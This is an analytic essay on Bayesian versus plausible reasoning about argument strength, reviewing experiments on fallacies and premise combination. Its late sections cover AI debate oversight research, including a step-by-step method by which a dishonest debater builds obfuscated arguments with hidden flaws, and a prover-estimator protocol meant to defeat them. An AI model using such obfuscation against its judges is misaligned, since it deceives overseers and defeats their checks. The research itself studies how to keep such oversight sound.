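On the probabilistic account, the ancient case of the two fighters involves ordinary conflicting evidence. The smaller man's plea raises the probability that the bigger man started the fight, and the bigger man's plea lowers it again. A juror has to combine the two pleas into one assessment, and she does not end up more convinced of both stories. If she did, she would accept bets that were bound to lose. Suppose exactly one of the men started the fight, and she gives a probability of 0.6 that it was the first man and 0.5 that it was the second. She would pay $6 for a bet that returns $10 if the first man started it and $5 for a bet that returns $10 if the second man did, so she would pay $11 in total and get back exactly $10.

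Both accusations can become more probable if there are other possibilities, such as that the men struck simultaneously or that nobody struck at all. Evidence of a fight would then make each man's story more probable and the story that there was no fight less probable. This explains much of the intuition that both pleas are plausible, although Rescher would say that a juror may also want to record the strength of each side before she combines them.

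### Arguments from ignorance

Textbooks list certain common arguments as fallacies, which seem convincing but should not be. One is the argument from ignorance, as in "Ghosts exist, because nobody has proved that they don't." But "This drug is safe, because nobody has found any side effects" has a similar form and can be a good argument. *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance* (Oaksford and Hahn, 2004) proposes that such arguments differ in strength because the probabilities involved differ.

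Suppose a trial detects toxic effects in 60 per cent of toxic drugs (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 90 per cent of safe ones (its specificity). If a drug has an even chance of being toxic before the trial, finding a toxic effect raises the probability that it is toxic to 0.6/(0.6 + 0.1) = 0.86. Finding none raises the probability that it is safe to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.4) = 0.69. The argument from a negative result is therefore weaker than the argument from a positive one, but it is still a good argument.

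When the prior is even, the positive argument is stronger if specificity is higher than sensitivity and the two add up to more than 1. Oaksford and Hahn argue that many clinical and psychological tests meet this condition. If the values for sensitivity and specificity were swapped, the negative argument would be stronger.

The argument that ghosts exist because nobody has proved they don't is weak. No test would be likely to detect ghosts, so nobody would have proved their absence whether they exist or not. If the probability of having no such proof is 1 when ghosts exist and 0.99 when they don't, the likelihood ratio is about 1.01. A person whose degree of belief in ghosts started at 0.01 would stay at almost exactly 0.01.

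In Oaksford and Hahn's experiment, which used two topics, people found positive arguments more convincing than negative ones, and arguments citing 50 tests more convincing than those citing one. Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir (2005), in *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?*, repeated the test with four new topics and 73 students and staff at Cardiff University. In one dialogue, Adam is "fairly convinced" that privatising public transport is beneficial, and Brenda tells him he can be certain because a research body said so in a newspaper interview. Other versions made the conclusion negative, replaced the research body with passers-by in a television street interview, or had Adam only "sort of believe" the claim at the start. Participants read every version and rated from 0 to 10 how convinced Adam should now be.

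| What varied | Average rating | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Type of argument | Positive: 4.53 | Negative: 4.27 |
| Source | More reliable: 5.58 | Less reliable: 3.21 |
| Adam's starting belief | Stronger: 4.47 | Weaker: 4.32 |

All three differences were statistically significant and in the direction the Bayesian account predicts. The largest does not favour that account over plausible reasoning, since Rescher also ranks claims by the reliability of their sources. The effect of prior belief looks smaller than Bayes' theorem implies. Suppose readers took "fairly convinced" to mean 0.7 and "sort of believe" to mean 0.55, and gave the argument a likelihood ratio of 2. Adam's belief should then rise to 0.82 or 0.71, a gap of more than one point on the scale, but the actual gap was 0.15 points. Either the two phrases meant nearly the same thing to readers, or readers gave Adam's starting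 belief less weight than Bayes' theorem requires.

The average of 3.21 for unreliable sources is also hard to interpret. Adam already leaned towards the conclusion, and a street interview that supports it should not make him less convinced. If 5 on the scale means an even chance, readers treated weak support as a reason for doubt. They might reasonably do so if they assumed that Brenda had nothing better to cite. Or they may have taken 0 to mean "no more convinced than before", in which case the ratings measure the change in belief rather than the final belief.

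Hahn and colleagues then tested arguments with the same form as the one about ghosts, in which the lack of a denial supports a positive claim. In their example, the organiser of a staff picnic says that Smith hasn't said he's not coming. If nobody has replied yet, this is no evidence that he's coming, but if everyone has replied, he is. The argument's strength depends on how complete the organiser's information is.

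In the experiment, 72 undergraduates rated how convincing they found arguments about a library catalogue, hospital notes, newspaper reports of a secret treaty and a train timetable. Each person saw one of four versions of each topic. The version with the ghost argument's form averaged 3.36 out of 10, which is low but well above zero. In the library case it averaged 6.16, compared with 4.0 for the usual kind of negative argument, but for two of the other topics it was the less convincing of the two. These results are good evidence that the form alone does not make the argument bad. They are weaker evidence for the probabilistic explanation, because Hahn and colleagues reported no separate ratings of how complete people thought each source was.

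Some philosophers explain the fallacy as an illegitimate attempt to shift the burden of proof. Hahn and colleagues object that this names the fallacy without explaining it. If the absence of a denial can be a good reason, as with the catalogue, then the speaker has met the burden. We still need to explain why it is a bad reason in the case of ghosts.

### Circular and slippery slope arguments

Hahn and Oaksford compare two circular arguments. One is that God exists because the Bible says so, and the Bible is the word of God. The other is that electrons exist because physicists see three-centimetre tracks in a cloud chamber, and such tracks are signatures of electrons. Both are circular in the same way as the Higgs boson argument, so under the weakest-premise rule neither can raise belief in its conclusion.

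The Bayesian analysis separates the observation, its interpretation and the hypothesis. The physicist is sure that there is a track, but not that an electron made it. Suppose that electrons, if they exist, have a 0.7 chance of leaving such a track, and that when no electron leaves one, something else does 10 per cent of the time. The probability of seeing a track is then 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.73 if electrons exist and 0.1 if they don't. Seeing the track therefore raises the probability that electrons exist from, say, 0.5 to 0.88.

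Now suppose that if God exists, there is a 0.7 chance that he is responsible for a book that says so, and that there is a 0.9 chance that people would have written such a book without him. The probability of the book is 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.97 if God exists and 0.9 if he does not, so someone who starts at 0.5 ends at only 0.52. The two arguments have the same structure and differ only in how likely other explanations are to produce the same observation. A reader who thinks people would be unlikely to write such a book on their own should find the argument stronger.

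Hahn and Oaksford (2007), in *The rationality of informal argumentation*, tested whether people's ratings of circular arguments depend on such factors. In one dialogue, John takes a loud noise for thunder because he thinks there is a thunderstorm, and Anne suggests it was an aeroplane. Readers found John's argument more convincing when the two were camping in woodland than when they lived near an airport, although the argument was equally circular in both places. Their ratings depended on how likely the rival explanation was.

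Slippery slope arguments oppose a first step because it will lead to a bad outcome. For these arguments, Hahn and Oaksford consider utility as well as probability. Utility measures how much a person values or fears an outcome. "Legalising cannabis will lead to more heroin use" is a stronger objection than "Legalising cannabis will lead to more people listening to reggae", even if both outcomes are equally likely. The heroin objection is stronger still when made against legalising cocaine, because increased heroin use then seems more probable. Utility matters when deciding what to do, so it should have no effect on a purely factual debate, such as one about why a bridge closed.

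In *The Psychological Mechanism of the Slippery Slope Argument*, Corner, Hahn and Oaksford (2011) found a reason why people might think one step makes the next more likely. Once people accept a borderline case as a member of a category, they are more willing to accept similar cases. People also rated slippery slope arguments as stronger when the first step and the feared outcome were more alike.

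### People's probabilities do not add up

Korb (2003) argues in *Bayesian Informal Logic and Fallacy* that some supposed errors of reasoning disappear when critics apply Bayesian principles correctly. The conjunction fallacy is harder to explain away. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) described Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright, and who as a student cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. They asked 142 students whether it was more probable that she is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. About 85 per cent chose the second, which cannot be more probable because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

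The conjunction fallacy does not favor plausible reasoning over the probabilistic account, because people who commit it break the rules of both. Under Rescher's conjunction rule, "bank teller and feminist" is exactly as plausible as its less plausible part, so it cannot rank above "bank teller".

The probabilities people assign to the parts of an event can also add up to more than the probability they assign to the whole. In *Support Theory*, Tversky and Koehler (1994) asked people for the probability that a death in the United States was due to natural causes. The average answer was 58 per cent. Other people judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and their average answers added up to 73 per cent.

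Costello and Watts (2014), in *Surprisingly Rational*, explain such errors by adding noise to probability theory. In their model, a person estimates a probability by recalling cases and counting those in which the event happened. She misreads each case with some small probability d, counting a yes as a no or the reverse. If the true proportion is P, her average estimate is:

(1 − 2d) × P + d

With d = 0.1, the average estimate is 0.8P + 0.1, which raises low probabilities and lowers high ones. Suppose a whole with a probability of 0.6 has three parts at 0.2 each. The average estimate is 0.58 for the whole and 0.26 for each part, so the estimates for the three parts add up to 0.78.

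In the model, the noise cancels on average in some combinations of probability estimates. In probability theory, P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) is always 0. The model's average is also 0, because the formula adds the error d twice and subtracts it twice. P(A and B) + P(A and not B) − P(A) is also always 0 in probability theory, but the model's average is d, because this formula adds the error twice and subtracts it once. Costello and Watts asked people to estimate the probabilities of various kinds of weather. As the model predicts, the averages were near 0 for the first combination and clearly above 0 for the second. If people simply ignored the rules of probability, there would be no reason to expect the first result.

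If single events and conjunctions were equally noisy, the conjunction should come out higher less than half of the time, but in the Linda problem it did so 85 per cent of the time. Costello and Watts later allowed conjunctions to be noisier. With d = 0.1 for "bank teller" and 0.2 for the conjunction, true probabilities of 0.05 and 0.04 produce average estimates of 0.14 and 0.22, which gives the fallacy. But unequal noise also weakens the model's best prediction, that the first combination averages 0. If "A and B" and "A or B" are both noisier than A and B alone, the noise cancels only when P(A) and P(B) add up to 1.

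Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020) offer another explanation in *The Bayesian Sampler*. In their model, a person remembers or imagines a few cases, then moves her estimate towards 0.5 because the sample is small. If she draws eight cases and adds one imaginary yes and one imaginary no, she reports 0.1 when none of the eight is a yes and 0.9 when all of them are. Her average estimate is 0.8P + 0.1, the same as in the noise model with d = 0.1. The adjustment is rational given so few cases, although it makes her answers inconsistent.

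Since the two models predict the same averages, researchers have compared them by how much people's answers vary when they judge the same event repeatedly. *A Unified Explanation of Variability and Bias in Human Probability Judgments* (Sundh, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) found that the relation between average and variability fits a small sample with a Bayesian adjustment. *Comparing Probabilistic Accounts of Probability Judgments* (Powell, 2023) reanalysed individual answers from Zhu and colleagues' experiments and found that noise in reading the samples explained them better. The choice between the models is still open, but in both, people's underlying beliefs are coherent, meaning that they obey the rules of probability.

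These distortions may be fairly harmless when a judge is choosing between two answers. If the true probabilities are 0.7 and 0.3, the average estimates are 0.66 and 0.34, which still add up to 1 and favour the same side. The distortions are riskier when the judge must estimate the probabilities of several premises separately and combine them.

### Repairing incoherent beliefs

Pollock raised a different objection, that the rules of probability do not determine how people should correct incoherent beliefs. Suppose the judge of the bridge debate assigns a probability of 0.6 to both corrosion and the design fault. She could restore coherence by lowering either one to 0.4, by giving each 0.5, or in endlessly many other ways, and her choice can decide the debate.

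Logic and plausible reasoning have the same limitation. In logic, someone who believes A, believes that A implies B, and denies B can become consistent by giving up any of the three. In plausible reasoning, if a conclusion ranks below its weakest premise, one can raise the conclusion or lower a premise. Walton's procedure always raises the conclusion, but the consequence condition does not require that. The objection therefore shows that coherence is not a complete guide to belief, but this is not enough for Pollock to reject it.

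One way to narrow the choice is to require that a repair make the judge more accurate whichever answer is right. Hahn and Hornikx cite a proof by Leitgeb and Pettigrew (2010) that being Bayesian minimises the inaccuracy of beliefs. A common measure of inaccuracy is the squared distance of each belief from the truth, which is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one. The judge's beliefs of 0.6 and 0.6 have an inaccuracy of 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52 whichever answer is right. Changing both beliefs to 0.5 lowers this to 0.5 in either case. Among coherent pairs, only those within about 0.01 of an even split improve accuracy in both cases. This rules out repairs that would clearly favour one side. A different measure of inaccuracy could select a different range.

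The noise and sampling models suggest another reply, which works only if one of them is correct. If the judge's underlying beliefs are coherent and only her reports are noisy, she has nothing to repair. Her two reports would add up to 1 on average, so a pair of 0.6s is a chance error, and an experimenter could ask her several times and take the average.

### What would count against the account

A single rating can't refute the Bayesian account, because some prior and likelihood ratio will always fit it. A judge who ends at 0.8 may have started at 0.5 with a likelihood ratio of 4, at 0.2 with a ratio of 16, or at 0.8 with a ratio of 1. A good fit is therefore weak evidence for the account if the experimenter chose these numbers after seeing the rating. *Rational argument, rational inference* describes a Bayesian model that explained 99 per cent of the variation in how people reason from conditionals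 such as "if a bird is a swan, then it is white", but the researchers had fitted the model to those data.

The same paper recommends fixing the prediction in advance, and cites an experiment by Harris, Hsu and Madsen (2012). Participants read five dialogues in which one person rejects something, such as a transport policy or a smoking ban in parks, because Hitler was in favour of it. They rated how convinced the listener should be that the policy was good, then estimated what proportion of good policies and what proportion of bad policies Hitler had been responsible for. Putting these estimates into Bayes' theorem predicted 92 per cent of the variation between topics, with no fitted parameters.

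That is a much harder test for the account to pass. But the figure describes averages over five topics, so it doesn't show that each participant reasoned this way. Participants also gave the estimates after their ratings, and may have chosen them to fit those ratings.

Some results would count against the account whatever probabilities people had in mind. One would be if people agreed that each of two independent arguments supports a conclusion, but were less convinced by both together than by the stronger one alone. No prior can produce that result, although averaging the strengths of the arguments would. To test this, the experimenter would have to choose the arguments at random and tell people so, because otherwise they might reasonably take a weak argument as a sign that the speaker had run out of good ones. The account would also fail if people reversed their ranking of two arguments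 when only their prior had changed.

Such failures would refute the account as a description of people's judgements, but not as a norm for them. Hahn and colleagues make this distinction harder to maintain because they use people's ratings both to test how people reason and as a source of intuitions about how strong arguments really are. If the ratings disagreed with the theory, either the people or the theory could be wrong. They also present the theory only as an account of what people's judgements achieve, and leave open how people reach them. A judge whose ratings match Bayes' theorem may have used a simpler rule that gives similar answers in the cases tested.

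## Arguments whose premises depend on each other

Linked arguments are useful for distinguishing plausible reasoning from probability theory, because the two combine premises differently. Under the weakest-premise rule, which Rescher derived from his consequence condition, a set of premises is as strong as its weakest member. In probability theory, the set's strength is the probability that all its members are true. If the premises are independent, meaning that the truth of one does not affect the probability of the others, this is the product of their probabilities.

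Suppose the judge of the bridge debate gives 0.6 to each of A's two claims, that the inspection found severe corrosion and that the county closes a bridge after such a finding. She gives 0.5 to B's one premise, that the retired engineer knows why the bridge closed and is reporting it honestly.

| Rule | A: corrosion | B: design fault | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest premise | 0.6 | 0.5 | A |
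| Multiplication | 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 | 0.5 | B |

The 0.36 is the probability that A's argument is sound, and the probability of A's conclusion may be higher. Corrosion could have been the reason even if one of the premises is false. The inspection may have found only moderate corrosion, and a nervous official may have closed the bridge anyway. If the chance of something like that is 0.1 whenever A's argument fails, the probability of corrosion is 0.36 + 0.64 × 0.1, or about 0.42. The product of the premises' probabilities is therefore a lower bound on the conclusion's probability if the premises are independent and the conclusion follows from them. A judge with good reasons to believe a claim should not start to doubt it because someone defends it with a long and weak argument.

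The same is true of B's side, since the engineer may be right without knowing the reason. But the two arguments can't both be sound, because only one answer is right, so the probability that neither is sound is 1 − 0.36 − 0.5 = 0.14. However the judge divides this remainder, the probability of corrosion is between 0.36 and 0.5 and that of the design fault is between 0.5 and 0.64, so A can at best tie.

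### When one premise affects the chance of another

The premises of a linked argument need each other to support the conclusion, but this does not tell the judge whether they are independent in the sense that matters for multiplying. The general rule in probability theory is:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A)

The judge has to estimate how likely the second premise is if the first is true. Suppose A read both the inspection finding and the closure policy in the same file, and the main doubt is whether the file is genuine. If the finding is true, the file is probably genuine, and the policy might have a probability of 0.9. Since the finding has a probability of 0.6, the probability that both premises are true is 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. Suppose instead that a county strict enough to close corroded bridges would also be strict about painting them. Severe corrosion would then be a sign that the county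 is lax, and the policy might have a probability of only 0.4 given the finding. The probability that both premises are true would then be 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24.

If two premises each have a probability of 0.6, the probability that both are true can be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.6. It is 0.2 if the premises are never false together, because each is false 40 per cent of the time and so at least one is false 80 per cent of the time. It is 0.6 if the premises are always true or false together. The weakest-premise rule always gives the highest possible value, so a judge who uses it in effect assumes the dependence that most favours the speaker.

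In the bridge debate, A can't win under any assumption about how the premises depend on each other, because B's 0.5 leaves at most 0.5 for A's pair of premises. A judge who follows Rescher can keep 0.6 for one side and 0.5 for the other, since Rescher's plausibilities don't have to add up to 1. If the engineer's testimony gives B's argument only 0.4, the winner can depend on whether A's premises are independent. A's argument gets 0.36 if they are, slightly less than B's, but 0.54 if they come from the same file, which makes corrosion more probable than not whatever else is true.

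A judge who multiplies without checking whether the premises depend on each other can also arrive at a probability that is too low. Suppose B splits the inspection finding into three claims: that there was an inspection, that it covered the main girders, and that it found severe corrosion in them. The judge gives them 0.8, 0.8 and 0.6, and multiplies to get 0.38. But the third claim can't be true unless the first two are, so the probability that all three are true is 0.6, as the weakest-premise rule gives. An opponent could make any detailed premise look weak by splitting it this way.

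### Two objections to multiplying

Rescher's grid and Pollock's survey are both meant to show that multiplying probabilities understates the support that good premises give a conclusion. In the grid, two fairly reliable sources agree on the central square, but the product of their reliabilities is only 0.49. Even so, that square is more than four times as probable as any other.

Whether a probability of 0.49 is enough to win a debate depends on what the opponent has to defend. An opponent who must name another square should lose, but one who only has to say that the object is somewhere else has a 0.51 probability of being right and should narrowly win. The weakest-premise rule gives the central square 0.7 in both debates, so a judge who considers only that number misses the difference.

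In Pollock's survey of 1,000 people, the chance that every record is correct is only 0.37. The chance that exactly 790 people oppose bullfighting sponsorship, the recorded number, is about 0.43, because a wrong "yes" and a wrong "no" cancel out. But people rarely cite a survey for its exact total. The chance of more than five errors is less than 0.001, so it is nearly certain that between 785 and 795 of these people are opposed.

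Many conclusions can hold even if some of their premises are false, but one wrong step may invalidate a mathematical proof. A judge can't tell from the premises' probabilities alone whether a conclusion needs all of them to be true.

### Tests of how people combine premises

Testimony is a linked argument. If someone reports that fifty experiments found no side effects from a drug, the report is good evidence that the drug is safe only if fifty such experiments would be good evidence and the speaker is reliable. Hahn, Harris and Corner (2009), in *Argument Content and Argument Source*, worked out how the strength of the evidence and the reliability of the source should combine on the probabilistic account, and then asked people to rate such arguments.

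In their model, the source is either reliable or not, and the chance of hearing a report is an average over the two cases:

P(report | h) = P(report | h, reliable) × P(reliable) + P(report | h, unreliable) × P(unreliable)

Suppose a source has a 0.6 chance of being reliable, and an unreliable source gives the report half the time whether h is true or false. If a reliable source would give the report with probability 0.9 when h is true and 0.1 when it is false, the overall probability of the report is 0.74 when h is true and 0.26 when it is false. A listener who initially gives h a probability of 0.5 should then raise it to 0.74, compared with 0.9 if she knew the source was reliable. Even with perfect evidence, where the 0.9 and 0.1 become 1 and 0, she should raise it only to 0.8. A doubtful source therefore limits how much a report can convince her, much as a weak premise does under Rescher's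 rules. The accounts differ below that limit because, on the probabilistic account, better evidence from the same doubtful source should still make her more convinced.

In the first experiment, 97 sixth-form psychology students in South Wales read short dialogues on four topics: the safety of a drug, the safety of a genetically modified crop, the release date of a games console, and whether a shop had a certain dress. In the drug dialogue, Dave tells Jimmy that the drug is safe because either one or fifty experiments found no side effects. Dave read this either in the journal *Science* or in a circular email. The students rated from 0 to 10 how convinced the listener should be. Every student saw all four combinations of source and evidence, each on a different topic.

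A more reliable source and stronger evidence each raised the ratings, and together they raised them by more than the sum of their separate effects. The published test statistics imply that stronger evidence added about 2.3 points when the source was reliable and about 1.3 points when it was not. If people simply added up source and evidence, as some persuasion researchers had suggested, the two increases would have been equal.

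Hahn and colleagues took this as support for multiplication, but they compared it with adding and not with the weakest-premise rule, which also predicts unequal increases. Suppose the two sources are worth 0.3 and 0.8 and the two bodies of evidence 0.5 and 0.9:

| Rule | Poor source, weak evidence | Poor source, strong evidence | Good source, weak evidence | Good source, strong evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
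| Weakest premise | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Multiplication | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.72 |
| Averaging | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.85 |

Under the weakest-premise rule, stronger evidence from the poor source makes no difference, because the source is still the weakest part. If the weak evidence were the weakest part instead, a better source would make no difference. The rule therefore predicts no increase in one of these two comparisons, whatever the numbers are. But the same statistics imply an increase of about 1.3 points when the poor source gives stronger evidence, and about 2.3 points when the weak evidence comes from a better source.

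This is evidence against the weakest-premise rule, although Hahn and colleagues did not analyse their data this way. It doesn't refute the rule, because the figures are averages. If some students thought the email was the weakest part and others thought a single experiment was, the averages could increase in both comparisons even if every student followed the rule. Each student rated only one argument for each combination, and on different topics, so the ratings can't show which rule any one student used. The evidence against adding also depends on the steps on the rating scale being equal. If going from 7 to 8 takes less extra conviction than going from 3 to 4, the unequal increases could come from the scale.

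In a second experiment, which measured people's own beliefs, 120 Cardiff undergraduates rated how strongly they believed that a drink called FIZZ would raise their energy, before and after reading a message from either a consumer watchdog or a circular email. The message cited laboratory tests, endorsements from athletes, or merely the drink's bubbles and name. Hahn and colleagues concluded that both experiments show the multiplicative relationship.

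In *Testing the descriptive validity of possibility theory in human judgments of uncertainty*, Raufaste, da Silva Neves and Mariné (2003) concluded, more in line with Rescher, that human judgement is essentially qualitative and closer to possibility theory than to probability theory. Possibility theory is a formal theory of uncertainty that uses minimums and maximums where probability theory uses products and sums. It gives each claim a degree of possibility and a degree of necessity, which is how far the evidence rules out the claim's being false. "A or B" is exactly as possible as the more possible of the two, and "A and B" is exactly as necessary as the less necessary. In four experiments, they first examined some of the theory's basic measures, then used a new rating instrument, the Ψ-scale, to compare its rules for "and" and "or" with those of probability. They also described a qualitative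 shortcut that expert radiologists used for conjunctions.

However, radiology may be a poor setting for telling the two rules apart, because two abnormalities on one film often have the same cause. If each has a probability of 0.6, and the second has a probability of 0.9 given the first, the probability of both is 0.54. Few rating scales could distinguish that from the minimum of 0.6, so a radiologist who reasoned perfectly about probabilities would appear to be taking the minimum.

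When claims are improbable, noise in people's estimates can also make it look as if they take the minimum of the probabilities instead of multiplying them. If two independent claims each have a probability of 0.2, the probability that both are true is 0.04. In Costello and Watts's noise model, with an error rate of 0.1 for single claims and 0.2 for conjunctions, the average estimates are 0.26 for each claim and 0.22 for both together, which is much closer to the minimum than to the product. If each claim has a probability of 0.9, the average estimates are 0.82 for each and 0.69 for both, so the estimate for both is clearly below the minimum.

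So Raufaste and colleagues have shown that people's judgements of conjunctions can resemble the minimum, but not that people ignore how risk accumulates across independent premises. Gaviria and Jiménez-Leal think probability describes people better, though their evidence mostly concerns sources. A cleaner test would vary the number of premises, using fairly probable ones that participants know to be independent. Increasing the number of premises from two to five, each with a probability of 0.8, changes nothing under the weakest-premise rule but lowers the product from 0.64 to 0.33.

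### Long arguments and hidden flaws

The two rules differ most for long arguments, which an AI system may need when defending a large computer program or a piece of research. If an argument needs all 100 of its independent steps to be right, and each has a probability of 0.99, the weakest-premise rule gives the argument a value of 0.99, while multiplication gives about 0.37.

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported trials in which people served as debaters and judges. They debated physics problems, such as ones about an iceberg and a train on a circular track. Crowd workers had proved inattentive judges, so Barnes and Christiano chose people who answered all five questions on a critical reasoning test correctly. They also required each judge to get at least one easy physics problem wrong, so that the debates would still be about something the judge did not know. A debater supported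 an answer with several claims, the debate moved to one of them, and whoever won the final round won the debate.

They found that a dishonest debater could often construct what they call an obfuscated argument, a long argument with a few flawed steps, built so that neither debater knows where the flaws are. The honest debater knows that the conclusion is wrong but can only say that each step has a small chance of being flawed.

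The dishonest debater can easily build such an argument for a false claim F. She picks a claim A that is equally likely to be true or false, and asserts both "A" and "if A, then F". In logic, a conditional is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. So exactly one of her assertions is false, the second if A is true and the first if A is false. To defend "A", she picks a new claim B, also equally likely to be true or false, and asserts both "if B, then A" and "if that conditional is true, then A". If A is true, both of these are true. If A is false, exactly one of them is false, the first if B is true and the second if B is false. She defends "if A, then F" in the same way, using another new claim. Each round doubles the number of assertions and leaves exactly one false, so after seven rounds she has 128 assertions, each with a 0.992 chance of being true.

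Prime numbers give a more concrete example. A computer can quickly show that a very large number is not prime, but may be unable to find its factors in a reasonable time. A dishonest debater who claims the number is prime can divide the range of possible factors into intervals and say that none of them contains a factor. Both debaters know she is wrong about at least one interval, but neither can tell which. Barnes and Christiano doubt that this example would fool anyone, because the judge might learn to distrust arguments like it. They found the physics arguments harder to tell from honest ones.

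Honest arguments can be long and fragile too. Barnes and Christiano drew up two honest argument trees, and each had around 30 claims when less than half of it was filled in. At the ends of the branches, the debaters' largest disagreement was about 100 per cent against 96 per cent. The judge often had to be at least 99 per cent sure of a claim to side with the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to ask. These small differences matter in a long argument, because 30 independent claims that are each 99 per cent likely have a 74 per cent chance of all being true, while at 96 per cent each the chance is 29 per cent.

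Barnes and Christiano do not discuss the weakest-premise rule, but applying it to their problem shows why neither rule helps. The probability of each step is the same in all three of these arguments:

| How the 100 steps are related | Chance that each is true | Chance that all are true |
|---|---|---|
| They are all true or all false together | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| They are independent | 0.99 | 0.37 |
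| Exactly one is false, and nobody knows which | 0.99 | 0 |

In every row, the weakest-premise rule gives 0.99 and multiplication gives 0.37. Both values are too high in the last row, which is where an obfuscated argument belongs. A judge who takes the minimum will accept such an argument, while a judge who multiplies may reject it but will also reject an honest argument of the same length. If both debaters offer 100 steps at 0.99 each, the debate is a tie under either rule.

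The problem also removes Walton's reason for the weakest-premise rule. He expected critics to attack the weakest premise, and speakers therefore to strengthen their weak premises. In an obfuscated argument no premise is noticeably weaker than the others, so the critic cannot tell which one to attack. An honest debater who picks one of the 100 steps at random has only a 1 per cent chance of finding the single false one.

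Checking a few steps doesn't help the judge much either. Suppose she thinks the argument's 100 steps contain either no flaw or exactly one. If she checks one step at random and it is correct, the likelihood ratio in favour of a flawless argument is only 1/0.99, or about 1.01. She would have to check 50 different steps and find them all correct to get a ratio of 2. Checking helps more if the argument is robust, meaning that its conclusion is right unless there are many flaws. If it would take ten flaws in 100 steps to make the conclusion false, checking ten steps and finding them all correct gives a ratio of about 3. Barnes and Christiano conclude that one can trust an argument only if a random search would find its flaws, either because the argument is short or because it would take many flaws to make its conclusion false.

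They had already changed the protocol to handle dependent premises. A debater who knows that A and B can't both be true, but not which of them is false, would mislead the judge by simply giving each a probability of 0.5. Under the revised rules, each answer is conditional on the earlier ones, so the debater can give A a probability of 0.5 and then give B a probability of 0 if A is true. This lets an honest debater say that an argument belongs in the last row of the table, but it gives the judge no reason to believe the claim, because a dishonest debater can say the same about an honest argument.

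The honest debater might argue that if their argument had a flaw, the opponent would have found it. For that to work, the judge has to see why flaws in that particular argument would be easy to find. An expert may know this only from having worked through many similar problems, and that experience is hard to convey in a debate.

The trials show that people can build such arguments, but Barnes and Christiano describe examples without reporting how often the arguments succeed. As far as they could tell, they could write an obfuscated argument for every physics question they studied, but they did not systematically test whether other experts could find the flaws.

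### Taking the combination away from the judge

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes a protocol in which the honest debater does not have to find the flaw in an argument. One system, the prover, answers a question and breaks its argument into subclaims. The other, the estimator, estimates the probability that each subclaim is true. The prover then picks one subclaim, says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high, too low or about right, and breaks it into smaller subclaims. The process repeats, and the human judge rules only on the claim the two systems reach in the last round.

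The estimator gives a probability to every combination of true and false subclaims, so it can represent how the subclaims depend on each other. Suppose the prover defends a false claim with four subclaims, exactly one of which is false, but neither system can tell which. The estimator divides its probability equally among the four possibilities. Each subclaim then has a 0.75 probability of being true, but the probability that all four are true is 0. Estimating that probability by taking the minimum of the four separate probabilities would give 0.75, and multiplying them would give 0.32.

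The prover picks one subclaim and says that 0.75 is too low. It splits this subclaim into four smaller ones, hiding any flaw in the same way. The estimator now gives a probability of 0.75 to all four being true, and divides the other 0.25 equally among the four ways in which exactly one could be false. Each smaller claim therefore has a 0.9375 probability of being true. The prover picks one and again says that the estimate is too low, and the judge checks the claim. If the claim is true, the prover gains 1 − 0.9375 = 0.0625. If it is false, the prover loses 0.9375. The claim is true 93.75 per cent of the time, so the prover gains nothing on average. In the older form of debate, the opponent would have had to guess which of 16 claims was false.

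An estimator can't win by giving every claim a low probability. In each round, the protocol compares the estimator's probability for a claim with the probability implied by its estimates for the subclaims, and an honest prover gains points if it correctly predicts which is higher. An estimator that gives a true claim a low probability must either stay pessimistic until the judge contradicts it or change its estimates along the way and lose points for the inconsistency. The rewards grow each round, so the last correction outweighs whatever the estimator gained earlier.

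The judge in this protocol answers one small question at the end, and a fixed procedure handles everything else, so she never has to decide how strong several premises are together. It would therefore not matter for these debates whether people naturally combine the strengths of premises by taking the minimum or by multiplying. People would still need to judge single claims correctly, because the proofs treat the human's answers as the truth.

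The protocol rejects some good arguments. An honest prover is sure to win only if its argument is stable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues define stability with a number ρ (rho). If each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most a ρ × ε chance of changing, however the errors depend on each other. In their example, the claim is that most studies of a drug found it effective, and two thirds of them did. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared, so ρ is 4. If each study has at most a 0.01 chance of being wrong, the claim about the majority has at most a 0.04 chance of being wrong.

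Pollock's survey has both kinds of conclusion. The claim that most of the 1,000 people oppose sponsorship is false only if at least 290 of the 790 opponents were recorded wrongly, so ρ is about 2.7. With an error rate of 0.001 per record, the claim has at most a 0.003 chance of being wrong, even if the errors are not independent. Any single error can make the claim that exactly 790 are opposed false, so ρ is 1,000 and the upper limit on the chance of error is 1, which is uninformative. The two rules from the bridge debate give nearly the same result for the first claim, since the minimum is 0.999 and the probability is at least 0.997, but they give different results for the second.

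An argument that needs every one of its 100 steps has a ρ of 100, so an honest prover may lose with it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this limitation because the protocol can't distinguish true arguments of this kind from false ones. They suggest that debaters could write mathematical subclaims as formal proofs for a computer to check, and use the protocol for claims that rest on a lot of uncertain evidence. An earlier version of the paper defined stability using conditional probabilities, which made the main theorem wrong. The July 2026 revision corrected the error.

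Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved these results as theorems and did not test the protocol on people or AI systems. They prove that a good estimator exists that needs only moderately more computation than the prover, but their procedure for constructing it requires knowing the right answers, so nobody could run it. Training would have to produce such an estimator another way. The computation it needs also grows exponentially with the number of subclaims per round, because the estimator has to consider every combination. Four subclaims have 16 combinations and twenty have more than a million, so the prover has to present a long argument a few claims at a time.

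## Several sources that agree or contradict each other

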